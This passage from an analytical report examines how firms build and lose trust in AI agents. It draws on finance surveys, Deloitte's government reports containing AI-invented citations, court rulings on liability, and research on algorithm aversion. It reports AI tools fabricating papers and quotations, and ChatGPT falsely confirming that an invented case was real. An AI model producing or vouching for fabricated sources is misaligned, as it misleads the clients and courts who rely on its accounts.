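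Prescriptions for mild acne vary much less than market-entry reports, so a consulting firm couldn't copy the numbers. It could copy the practice of setting targets in advance and having someone other than the agent's supplier decide whether the agent has met them. It would also need a rule for moving the agent back a stage, for example after a serious error or a change of model.

### Juniors and seniors in finance

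Few finance firms seem to have controls as explicit as Utah's. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) reports a survey by Macabacus, which sells software for producing and checking financial models and presentations. Only 23% of firms had comprehensive safeguards, which Macabacus defined as approved tools, accuracy checks, brand compliance and structured review. Yet 87% of respondents used AI at least weekly to produce models and client presentations.

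Trust differed by rank. Among analysts and associates, 43% said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of vice presidents and directors. The senior group was also six percentage points more likely to say it had made them less confident.

Seniors may be better calibrated, since they see the errors of many juniors and answer to the client. But they may also use the tools less and so know less about what current models can do. The survey can't show which group is better calibrated because it didn't measure how accurate the work was. In the studies by Ma and colleagues and by Dissanayake and colleagues, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether their work was right, so neither seniors' nor juniors' confidence is good evidence of accuracy. The gap in confidence still matters, because a junior who is confident in a model may pass its output up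 with less checking, and a senior who assumes that the junior checked it may look only at the conclusions.

Randall also reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. Nearly half of them chose the answer "probably, but no one noticed". The survey recorded individuals' beliefs, and some of the errors may never have left the firm, so it does not establish the claim in the article's headline that most firms have sent clients an error. The respondents were users of Macabacus, which has an interest in the result. Its press release, *62% of financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a* (2026), promotes its AI-powered review tools.

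### Two Deloitte reports

People outside the firm often find the errors that become public. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* dates the report's publication to 4 July 2025 and the discovery of its errors to August. According to Fortune (2025), the errors included references to non-existent research papers and a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

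Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors and alerted the media. Accounting Times reports that he spotted more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues and Paul Karp of the *Australian Financial Review* broke the story. Rudge knew the people the report claimed to cite, which helped him notice what the reviewers missed.

The client didn't find the errors either. *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) describes a Senate hearing in which the Finance Department said it had learned of them from the media and that the refund was A$97,587. CFO Dive puts the original contract value at about A$440,000, so Deloitte returned about 22% of it. The Australian Greens party called this measly. A partial refund isn't absurd, since the government still had a corrected report, but the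 amount doesn't measure the staff time or public confidence lost because of the errors.

Seven weeks after the Australian refund became public, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reported false citations in a C$1.6 million plan that Deloitte had written for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province short of doctors and nurses. The government had published the plan in May 2025, before the Australian case came to light, so the errors weren't a failure to learn from that case. According to Fortune (2025), the 526-page report drew on made-up papers for its cost-effectiveness analyses and credited real researchers with papers they hadn't worked on.

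CTV News reports that one of the invented papers supposedly examined the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers within the province instead of overseas. That question bears directly on the plan, which was meant to guide ten years of hiring. Deloitte acknowledged that citations were wrong but stood by the plan, according to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*. The recommendations may well be sound despite the false sources, but readers can no longer tell which conclusions rest on real evidence, and they have to check citations they would otherwise have trusted.

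The province asked Deloitte to check its own work, and later changed its rules for every supplier, including firms that had never submitted a false citation. CFJC Today's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026) reports that companies bidding for government contracts must now state whether they intend to use AI, and that the province can audit how they use it. False citations had also turned up in an earlier report on education, so Deloitte wasn't the only cause.

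### Who answers for an unchecked claim

After the errors in its Canadian healthcare report came out, Deloitte said it was "fully responsible for the quality of our work", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. Courts and professional bodies have similarly held the person or firm that delivers a claim responsible for it.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes. The judge wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave the customer wrong information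 about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The American Bar Association reached a similar conclusion in its Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which advises lawyers on generative AI. Lawyers remain responsible for their work, and how much they need to verify depends on the tool and the task. Managers must also set clear policies on using the technology. The opinion is guidance, not law, but it supports matching the amount of review to the risk, without skipping review altogether.

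Utah wrote the same principle into its contract with Nolla. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. Nolla's terms of service can't exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause, and the company can't advertise the agreement as a state endorsement.

Responsibility is easy to establish when an agent invents a case or paper, because nobody can defend the invention, but harder when it makes a wrong judgement. If the pump manufacturer loses money because the market was smaller than the report estimated, the consultants could argue that a careful human might have made the same estimate. A record of who checked the figure and how would strengthen their position.

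Clients have some responsibility too, at least to their own stakeholders. Shepherd, a public policy researcher quoted by paNOW, says a government employee who submitted work based on false evidence would be "up for reprimand at the very least". Experts in the same article argue that governments need to change how they oversee consultants' contracts.

In the model by Huang and colleagues, workers check less than their employer wants because the employer bears most of the loss. Holding the firm liable, for example through a court fine, gives the employer more to lose, but its staff will check more only if the firm rewards careful checking or allows time for it.

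### Does trust fall faster than it grows?

When errors are rare, trust should fall faster than it grows. After 300 clean checks, the upper limit on an agent's error rate is 1%. One more clean check lowers it by about 0.003 percentage points. If that check finds an error instead, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and returning it to 1% takes about 170 more clean checks. A manager who reacts far more strongly to one failure than to one success may therefore be well calibrated. The asymmetry disappears for an agent that is wrong half the time, because a failure is then no more surprising than a success.

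People can still overreact to errors. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts became less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. A firm that drops an agent after one embarrassing error could likewise return to a process that makes more errors. The algorithms studied only made numerical forecasts, so people may be more forgiving of an agent that converses fluently.

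Trust falls quickly after errors that people discover, but it can stay the same after errors they miss. In the study by Ding and colleagues, hidden flaws in a chatbot's answers usually left the estimate of the user's trust unchanged. Much of the difference from *Algorithm Aversion* may arise because its participants saw how far off each forecast was, while the chatbot's users had to spot the flaws themselves. If an error did reach someone unnoticed, as some of the finance professionals thought had "probably" happened, that person had no reason to trust the work less.

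An organisation's trust in an agent can therefore grow for months while errors go undiscovered, then collapse when an outsider finds one. With random checks, trust falls earlier and by less. If Carla's team finds the wrong duty in its own sample, it can correct the figure and review that kind of claim more closely, but it may lose the client if the manufacturer finds the error after building an assembly plant.

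There is less evidence on what repairs trust. Admitting errors quickly seems to help with courts. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers stood by invented cases after their opponents raised the problem. The judge noted that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted it soon afterwards.

Giving people some control can also keep them using an imperfect system. In later experiments, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst et al., 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an algorithm they knew to be imperfect if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. This helps a firm that has lost trust in a good agent, but it is risky with a poor one because people might feel in control after making changes that fix nothing.

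An apology or a refund compensates the client but doesn't show that the next report will be better. To show that, the firm has to find out why the error happened. If the agent applied the wrong duty because nobody gave it the shipping plan, the team can add the plan to its standard instructions, look for the same mistake in earlier reports, and check every duty until the agent has a long enough new record of getting them right. The team doesn't need to resume checking every market figure, because the error gives little reason to doubt those. If nobody can identify the cause, the team has reason to restore review more widely.

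Some firms give part of their AI agents' work back to people. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human, but kept the assistant for much of the work. An average across millions of mostly routine chats can look good even when the hardest ones go badly, so a firm in this position needs to track difficult cases separately before deciding which to give back to people.
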